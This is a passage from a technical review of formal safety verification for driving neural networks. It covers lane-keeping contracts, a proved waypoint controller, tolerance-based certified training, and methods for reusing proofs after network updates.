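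1. They collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear function from the true values to the network's estimates. This captures systematic errors, such as an offset that the network always underestimates.
2. They used an optimiser to find the nearest estimate that would make the controller violate the safety requirement.
3. They allowed every estimate that is closer to the fitted function than this one. The allowed estimates form a disc around the fitted value.

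The size of the disc therefore depends on how much error the controller can tolerate, not on how accurate the network is. Hsieh and colleagues then used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to prove that the controller and the equations of motion meet the requirement for every estimate in the discs. However, they checked whether LaneNet's estimates lie in the discs only by testing samples.

In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the estimates satisfied the contracts. The share was very low where the car was well positioned, and where its offset and heading partly cancelled each other. The tracking error must never increase from one step to the next, which in these states leaves almost no room for errors in the estimate. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem around the lane centre, because a car there is in no danger. The contracts also fitted better when the test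 images showed only two-lane roads instead of roads with two, four and six lanes.

A share of 90% is far from a guarantee for a whole drive. At ten images a second, an estimate would fall outside its disc about once a second on average. The proof does not cover these steps, though the car would not necessarily crash. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images were spread evenly over the states and real driving is not.

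### A proved controller for a given waypoint

Many direct perception networks output a waypoint, and the vehicle must then steer to it. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues proved when a vehicle can do this. Their waypoints consist of a position, a heading, a speed limit and an error margin. A vehicle cannot reach every waypoint. For example, one 2 metres to the left and 1 metre ahead, with the same heading, would need a sharper turn than a car can make.

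They describe the vehicle by the centres of its tightest left and right turns. The vehicle has reached the waypoint when both centres are close enough to the positions they would have if it stood exactly on the waypoint with the right heading. This combines the errors in position and heading in one test, and it turns the set of states from which the waypoint is reachable into a region bounded by straight lines and circles. They then proved two theorems with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems:

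- A safe command in a safe state leads to another safe state.
- In every safe state, the vehicle has either reached the waypoint or still has a safe command available.

Together, the theorems show that, with no limit on time, the vehicle can always avoid positions from which it cannot reach the waypoint. ModelPlex, a tool within KeYmaera X, turns the proof into a runtime check that replaces unsafe commands from a neural controller with safe ones. The proof took several months of work. The check consists of a few inequalities and takes almost no computing time.

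The theorems assume a simplified vehicle, a point on flat ground that can change its steering instantly. In a simple simulation, an early neural controller reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. The real vehicle, a US Army off-road vehicle, responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. Kopylov and colleagues trained a new controller on a better simulation, and the test team found that it followed paths more closely than the vehicle's existing conventional controller. But the verified safety check does not yet apply to the real vehicle, because the theorems cover only the simplified one.

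The proof also takes the waypoint as given. In an early test, the vehicle's planning software often produced waypoints outside the region that had been proved feasible at the time, in some cases only because that region was too narrow. If a direct perception network replaced the planner, an engineer could approximate the circles with straight lines, define an infeasible waypoint as the forbidden output, and try to prove by analyzing the last layers that the network never produces one. This would connect the two proofs, but it would not show that the waypoint lies on the road, because a waypoint off the road can also be feasible.

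### From the surrogate or contract to the real camera

None of these closed-loop proofs covers a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and even their reference images came from a simulator. A surrogate trained in one virtual town may be unable to generate images of a wet road or an unusually shaped obstacle, and the proof does not cover images it cannot generate. Contracts have a similar weakness. The lane-keeping contracts came from straight roads by day and at dawn, so the network may violate them on a bend at night.

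For each state, a surrogate proof uses only the range of estimates that the network computes from the generated images, so these images don't have to match real ones pixel by pixel. If the estimate from every real image also lies in the range for its state, and the equations of motion are accurate, the real car stays within the computed reachable sets. A surrogate thus implies a contract. An engineer can test either one by recording real approaches to an obstacle with a precise distance sensor, running the network on the camera images, and counting the approaches in which an estimate leaves its range.

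Each approach counts as one observation, like each bend used to test the input classifier. A thousand independent approaches without a violation would therefore show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of similar approaches contain a violation. Geng and colleagues propose, as future work, a related statistical limit on how far the real trajectory can stray from the surrogate's.

Such a test is valid only for the roads and weather in which the engineer recorded the data, and the car has no simple way to detect when it has left those conditions. A runtime monitor needs the true distance or lane position to check the contract. If another sensor measures that quantity reliably, the car can compare the measurement with the network's output, but then it could also use the sensor for control. Without such a sensor, the contract remains an assumption that nobody can check while the car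 is driving.

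## Training for provability and repeating the proof after an update

The proofs described so far are attempted without changing the network. Many fail because the computed output ranges are too wide, or because small changes in the input actually move the output too far. An engineer can address both problems during training by penalising wide output ranges. But any later training changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Cheng and Yan expect networks for automated driving to go through several such updates, so an engineer also needs a way to repeat a proof without starting again.

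### A loss function with a tolerance

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the errors on the training images. The usual loss for affordances is the mean squared error, which penalises every deviation from the label, however small. Cheng considers this too strict because the labels are imprecise. In a preliminary test, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image often differed by 10 pixels. A contract between a car maker and a supplier may also allow a certain amount of error.

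The tolerance loss is therefore zero for any output within Δ of its label. Beyond that, it is the squared distance to the nearer edge of the tolerance range. With a label of 320 pixels and a Δ of 10, a prediction of 312 has a loss of 0 and a prediction of 335 has a loss of 5² = 25. Predictions that are already good enough then have no effect on training, which concentrates on the bad ones. With Δ = 0, the loss is the ordinary mean squared error.

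### A penalty on the output range

Cheng then applies the same tolerance to a range of outputs. For each training image, the training software computes the feature vector at a chosen layer and lets every feature move up or down by at most κ. It propagates this box of feature values to the output with interval bounds. For each part of the resulting output range that lies outside the tolerance, the penalty is the distance from that part's midpoint to the edge of the tolerance.

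Suppose the tolerance runs from −1 to 4 and the output range from −2 to 5.5. The part below the tolerance has its midpoint at −1.5, which is 0.5 from the edge. The part above has its midpoint at 4.75, which is 0.75 from the edge. The penalty is

0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25

The penalty always equals the average distance by which the two ends of the range miss the tolerance, here (1 + 1.5) / 2. The software therefore needs only the two ends, and a graphics processor can do the calculation with standard operations. The training loss squares the penalty for each output, adds the squares and averages over the images. An engineer can train first with the mean squared error, then with the tolerance, and finally with an increasing κ.

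If only a weighted sum follows the chosen layer, the range extends above and below the prediction by κ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty therefore favours small weights after that layer, which also give a verifier tighter bounds.

Training can also reduce the penalty without making the network more robust to changes in the image, which Cheng does not discuss. If training multiplies all features at the chosen layer by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, a ReLU network computes the same output for every image. But a shift of κ in a feature now moves the output only a tenth as far, so the penalty falls. A value such as κ = 0.01 therefore means little without knowing how large the features are. Freezing the layers before the chosen one during this stage of training would prevent the rescaling.

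### The guarantee near the training images

If the loss falls to exactly 0, Cheng can guarantee that the output for a new image lies within Δ of a training image's label whenever every feature of the new image lies within κ of the same feature of that training image.

This needs no input classifier, because the label already gives the right output for each small box. It also avoids using one large region full of feature vectors that no image produces. However, the boxes can miss new images that are very similar to training images. With κ = 0.01, a difference of 0.02 in a single feature puts a new image outside a training image's box. The boxes resemble the pixel-wise balls around single photographs, although two similar road scenes are probably closer together in a late layer than in their pixels.

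The guarantee is also based on the training image's label, which may be wrong for the new image. If worn markings and a repair seam make a right-hand bend produce the features of a left-hand bend, the network is guaranteed to steer left.

In practice the loss does not reach 0. Cheng suggests a smaller κ to compensate for the loose interval bounds. The proof of the guarantee applies to each training image separately, so it still holds around every image whose penalty is 0, and an engineer could report the share of such images. Even with zero loss, Cheng considers the guarantee insufficient for images in the operational design domain that are far from the training data, and recommends adding tests and formal verification.

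### The lane-centre experiment

Cheng tried the method on TuSimple, a public dataset for lane detection. The network had one output, the horizontal position of the centre of the car's lane at a fixed height in the image. The label was the midpoint between the lane markings to the left and right of the car. The input was a grey image of 320 by 128 pixels, cropped and shrunk from 1,280 by 720. Images whose lane centre was at least 100 pixels from the middle were rare, so they appeared more than once in the training data.

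Twenty networks with different random starting weights trained for 30 passes through the data with the ordinary loss. The best six then trained for ten more passes with the new loss, using a Δ of 10 pixels and a κ of 0.01 at a late, fully connected layer. Their average accuracy hardly changed.

To measure robustness, Cheng attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in the direction that should move the output most. For images on which the prediction had been perfect, Cheng looked for the smallest ε that shifted the output by 80 pixels. After the additional training, this ε rose for a large share of the images in some networks but stayed largely the same in at least one.

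These gains are weak evidence for provability. The attack takes a single step, and an attack with many small steps might succeed with a smaller ε. A shift of 80 pixels is also eight times the tolerance, so a network that resists a shift that large may still exceed the tolerance easily. Cheng compared each network with its own earlier state, so some of the gain could come from the ten extra passes of training. The study does not report the share of images with a penalty of 0 or test whether a verifier could prove more about the retrained networks. Cheng describes the work as a first step and calls for experiments with more datasets and other choices of Δ, κ and layer.

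### Certified training since 2019

Certified training methods include computed bounds in the loss. Cheng noted that the earlier ones were all for classifiers and changed the pixels rather than the features. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) compares newer methods, which are also for classifiers. One of them, SABR, computes bounds only for small, selected parts of the permitted input region, which makes the bounds tighter and reduces accuracy less. Another, TAPS, combines interval bounds with a search for bad inputs. Its estimate of the worst case is more precise but no longer sound, so a low training loss is not by itself a proof.

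Training a network to be provable under one disturbance doesn't necessarily help with another. Das and colleagues wanted to verify networks against changes in which selected pixels can take any value and the rest stay fixed. They left the SABR and TAPS networks out of the final evaluation because their verifiers proved much less about them. A steering network trained to be provable under small shifts of its features may likewise be hard to verify for fog.

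A network that outputs numbers can also go through a separate test after training. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses training only to find promising controllers, because searching for a controller and its stability proof together is a hard (nonconvex) problem. The guarantee comes from a test that does not depend on how the training went. The same approach would suit a direct perception network, which could be trained with a range penalty and then checked with an independent verifier to establish which properties hold.

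"Provably robust" can also describe training that tolerates contaminated data, as in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026). Such training gives no guarantee about how the network handles a disturbed camera image.

### Why an update voids the proof

The MILP behind a proof contains the network's weights as constants, so the result holds only for those weights. In the two-feature example, the late part was y = n1 − n2, the difference between the features stayed within 0.2, and the property forbade y ≥ 0.5 on a right bend. Suppose fine-tuning (further training in small steps) changes the late part to

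y = 1.2 · n1 − 0.8 · n2

The point n1 = 1, n2 = 0.8 lies in the old feature set, and the input classifier h labels it a right bend. The old network outputs 0.2 there, but the new one outputs 1.2 − 0.64 = 0.56, which violates the property.

New data can make it necessary to repeat a proof even if the network's weights stay the same. When the runtime monitor flags images that turn out to show ordinary driving, the engineer has to enlarge the feature set to include them, and the old proof covers only the old set. Often the engineer also trains the network on these images, which changes the weights too.

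### Reusing the ranges of the old proof

Cheng and Yan assume that the engineer has kept the ranges computed for each layer in the old proof. The first layer maps every allowed input into the first range, each later layer maps the previous range into its own, and the last range contains only safe outputs.

If only the input set has grown, it is enough to show that the new values fall within the old proof's ranges at some layer, since that proof covers everything after it. In the four-neuron network, the old range for n4 had an upper bound of 12. With the larger input set, interval bounds give 12.4, but an exact calculation over just two layers gives 6.2, which is within the old range. If this check fails, the verifier computes new ranges layer by layer and checks again at each one.

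If the weights have changed, the verifier can check each layer separately to see whether it still maps its old input range into its old output range. The checks are independent, so they can all run in parallel, and each involves the ReLUs of only one layer.

Such tests need some slack in the old ranges, but plain interval bounds are exact for each neuron across a single layer, so they leave none. In the four-neuron network, with inputs between −1 and 1, the old range of n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2) runs from 0 to 3. If fine-tuning raises the weight of x1 from 1 to 1.01, n1 can reach 3.01 and the test fails. Testing the first two layers together succeeds, because n4 still reaches only about 6 while its old range extends to 12. Cheng and Yan allow this grouping. For a six-layer network, the engineer could keep only the ranges after layers 2 and 4 and solve three problems of two layers each. Larger groups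 succeed more often but take longer to solve.

When one range fails, the verifier can widen it and carry the wider range forward through the network until the result fits inside an old range again. In the worst case, it never fits, and the engineer has to verify the whole network from scratch.

Another method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change. With a constant of 100, moving the input by a distance of 0.02 changes the output by at most 2. In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs range from 1 to 2, and the new set extends each range by 0.01 at both ends. Every new point then lies within 0.02 of an old one. The old outputs lay between 1 and 8, so the new ones lie between

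1 − 2 = −1 and 8 + 2 = 10

If the safe outputs run from −10 to 10, the property still holds, and the verifier did not have to analyse the network again. The bound is looser when there are many features. If each of 256 features gains 0.01 at both ends, a new point can be 0.01 × √256 = 0.16 away from the old set, and the output could change by 16. The new range would run from −15 to 24, which extends beyond the safe outputs, so it would not prove the property. The constant also belongs to one set of weights, so a changed network needs a new one.

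### Time savings on the one-tenth-scale vehicle

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of ranges on the small vehicle that followed a race track. Its waypoint network was first trained to classify everyday objects and then, with a new last layer, trained on hand-labelled images of the track to find waypoints.

After proving the property on the layers that follow the convolutions, they let the vehicle drive and widened the recorded feature ranges whenever an image's features fell outside them. They also fine-tuned the network four times, each starting from the previous version. To repeat the proof, they split the verified layers into two parts. The table gives the time for each repeated proof as a share of the original proof's time.

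| What changed | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger feature set, same network | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Changed network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

Cheng and Yan attribute the 37.52% to the short original proof in that case, which left less time to save. The figures for the changed networks count only the slower of the two parts, on the assumption that both run at once. On a single processor, the total could be up to twice as high, so the 37.52% could rise to about 75%. The property held in every case, so the experiment doesn't show how often reuse fails or how much time a failed attempt adds.

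### What fails when the early layers change

In all four updates, Cheng and Yan froze the weights of the convolutions, so an image had the same feature vector before and after fine-tuning. The savings in the table depend on this. If the early layers change too, every image gets a new feature vector, and the recorded ranges describe features that no longer exist. A neuron that used to respond to the left lane marking might now respond to something else. The engineer then has to redo most of the work:

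| | Only late layers change | Early layers change too |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set | Stays valid for old images | Needs all images again |
| Input classifier h | Stays valid | Needs new training and a new estimate of its miss rate |
| Runtime monitor | Keeps its limits | Needs new limits and a new warning rate |
| Proof | Can reuse old ranges | Starts again |

The people's labels remain usable in both cases, and they may be the most expensive part.

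Freezing the early layers limits what an update can repair. If a right-hand bend and a left-hand bend produce the same feature vector, no change to the late layers can separate them. To fix this, an engineer must retrain the early layers and do a new proof. For a smaller fault, such as a waypoint slightly too far left in tunnels, fine-tuning the late layers may be enough.

### Reusing the verifier's search

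A verifier that uses branch and bound spends most of its time finding where to split the problem, and later methods reuse these splits. In a small example from *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021), a network's input lies between −5 and 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. Bounding the whole input range at once gives outputs from 0 to 13, which is inconclusive. After a split at −1, the two halves give 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, so the property holds. If the network then changes slightly, the verifier can start with these two halves.

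They hope to repeat proofs this way while a system is running, and report speed-ups of up to 100 times. For fine-tuning, however, they assume that only the last layer changes.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, allow an update to change every layer of the network. Their tool, IVAN, stores the tree of ReLU splits from the old proof, removes splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the rest. In their worked example, a fresh proof of the changed network needs nine bound computations and IVAN needs three. IVAN recomputes all bounds with the new weights, so a poor tree can slow verification but can't produce a false proof.

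Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers after rounding the weights, as engineers do to fit a network into a car's processor. IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as a fresh proof with 16-bit weights, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast with 8-bit weights. When they instead changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was still faster on all five networks, but at 10% it was slower than a fresh proof on four of them. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than ordinary fine-tuning.

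Less of this applies to a MILP proof like the one for the Audi network. Commercial MILP solvers can start from an earlier solution, but Ugare and colleagues found that this saved hardly any time. Cheng and Yan add that the constraints these solvers derive during a search can become invalid when the input set grows.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has proved impossible. These stay impossible when the input set shrinks, but a larger set or new weights could make them possible, so the method does not help after an update. It could help an engineer find the largest feature set on which a proof succeeds, because that search tries many sets on one network. In a similar search for the largest safe change to images of handwritten digits, the method cut the average time from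 316 to 234 seconds.

An update can also break a property that used to hold, and then finding a counterexample quickly is more useful than a quick proof. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the tree from the earlier verification to search the parts most likely to contain a counterexample first. On 1,445 problems, their method was clearly faster than IVAN where a counterexample existed and about equally fast where the property held.

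### Certified training and reusable proofs

Certified training can also make proofs easier to reuse. Das and colleagues studied middle-layer boxes that a verifier has already proved safe. If the values for a new problem fall inside such a box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers, just as it can when values re-enter the old chain. The box must be wide enough to contain the values from many problems, but a wider box leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the proof for the box may fail.

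In networks with certified training, the same ReLUs tended to be decided from one problem to the next, and more problems fell inside a stored box. For one such MNIST network, 87% of the problems did, and the verifier ran 1.9 times as fast. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, none did, and checking the boxes made the verifier about 11% slower. However, an MNIST network with ordinary training reached 56%, a higher share than for one of the certified networks. Das and colleagues therefore try 200 sample problems first and use stored boxes only if they are likely to save time. Their experiments varied the images but kept each network fixed, so the benefit for updated networks remains untested.

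### Proving a range of weights in advance

An engineer can also prepare for future updates. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) compute a region around the current weights in which every network has the required property. Whenever training moves the weights out of this region, their method moves them back into it. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

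The two-feature example shows how this works. Let the late part be y = a · n1 − b · n2, where a and b both start at 1. If each may change by up to d, the worst case on a right bend is a = 1 + d and b = 1 − d at the point n1 = 1, n2 = 0.8:

(1 + d) − 0.8 · (1 − d) = 0.2 + 1.8 · d

This stays below 0.5 as long as d is less than 1/6. The engineer can therefore fine-tune both weights to any values between 0.84 and 1.16 without repeating the proof, provided the feature set stays the same.

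*SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error, notes that interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which limits the size of the certified region. This favours verifying only a short late part of the network, as in the Audi proof. The region may also exclude the weights that would fix the fault that prompted the update.

If an update leaves the region, a proof that bounds the difference between the two networks might still extend the old result to the new one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* examines how to prove that a pruned and retrained network behaves equivalently to the validated original. In the two-feature example, the old output never exceeded 0.2 on the feature set, so any new late part whose output differs by less than 0.3 on that set still satisfies the property. If the early layers have also changed, the comparison has to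 start from the pixels, and the size of the whole network is again an obstacle.
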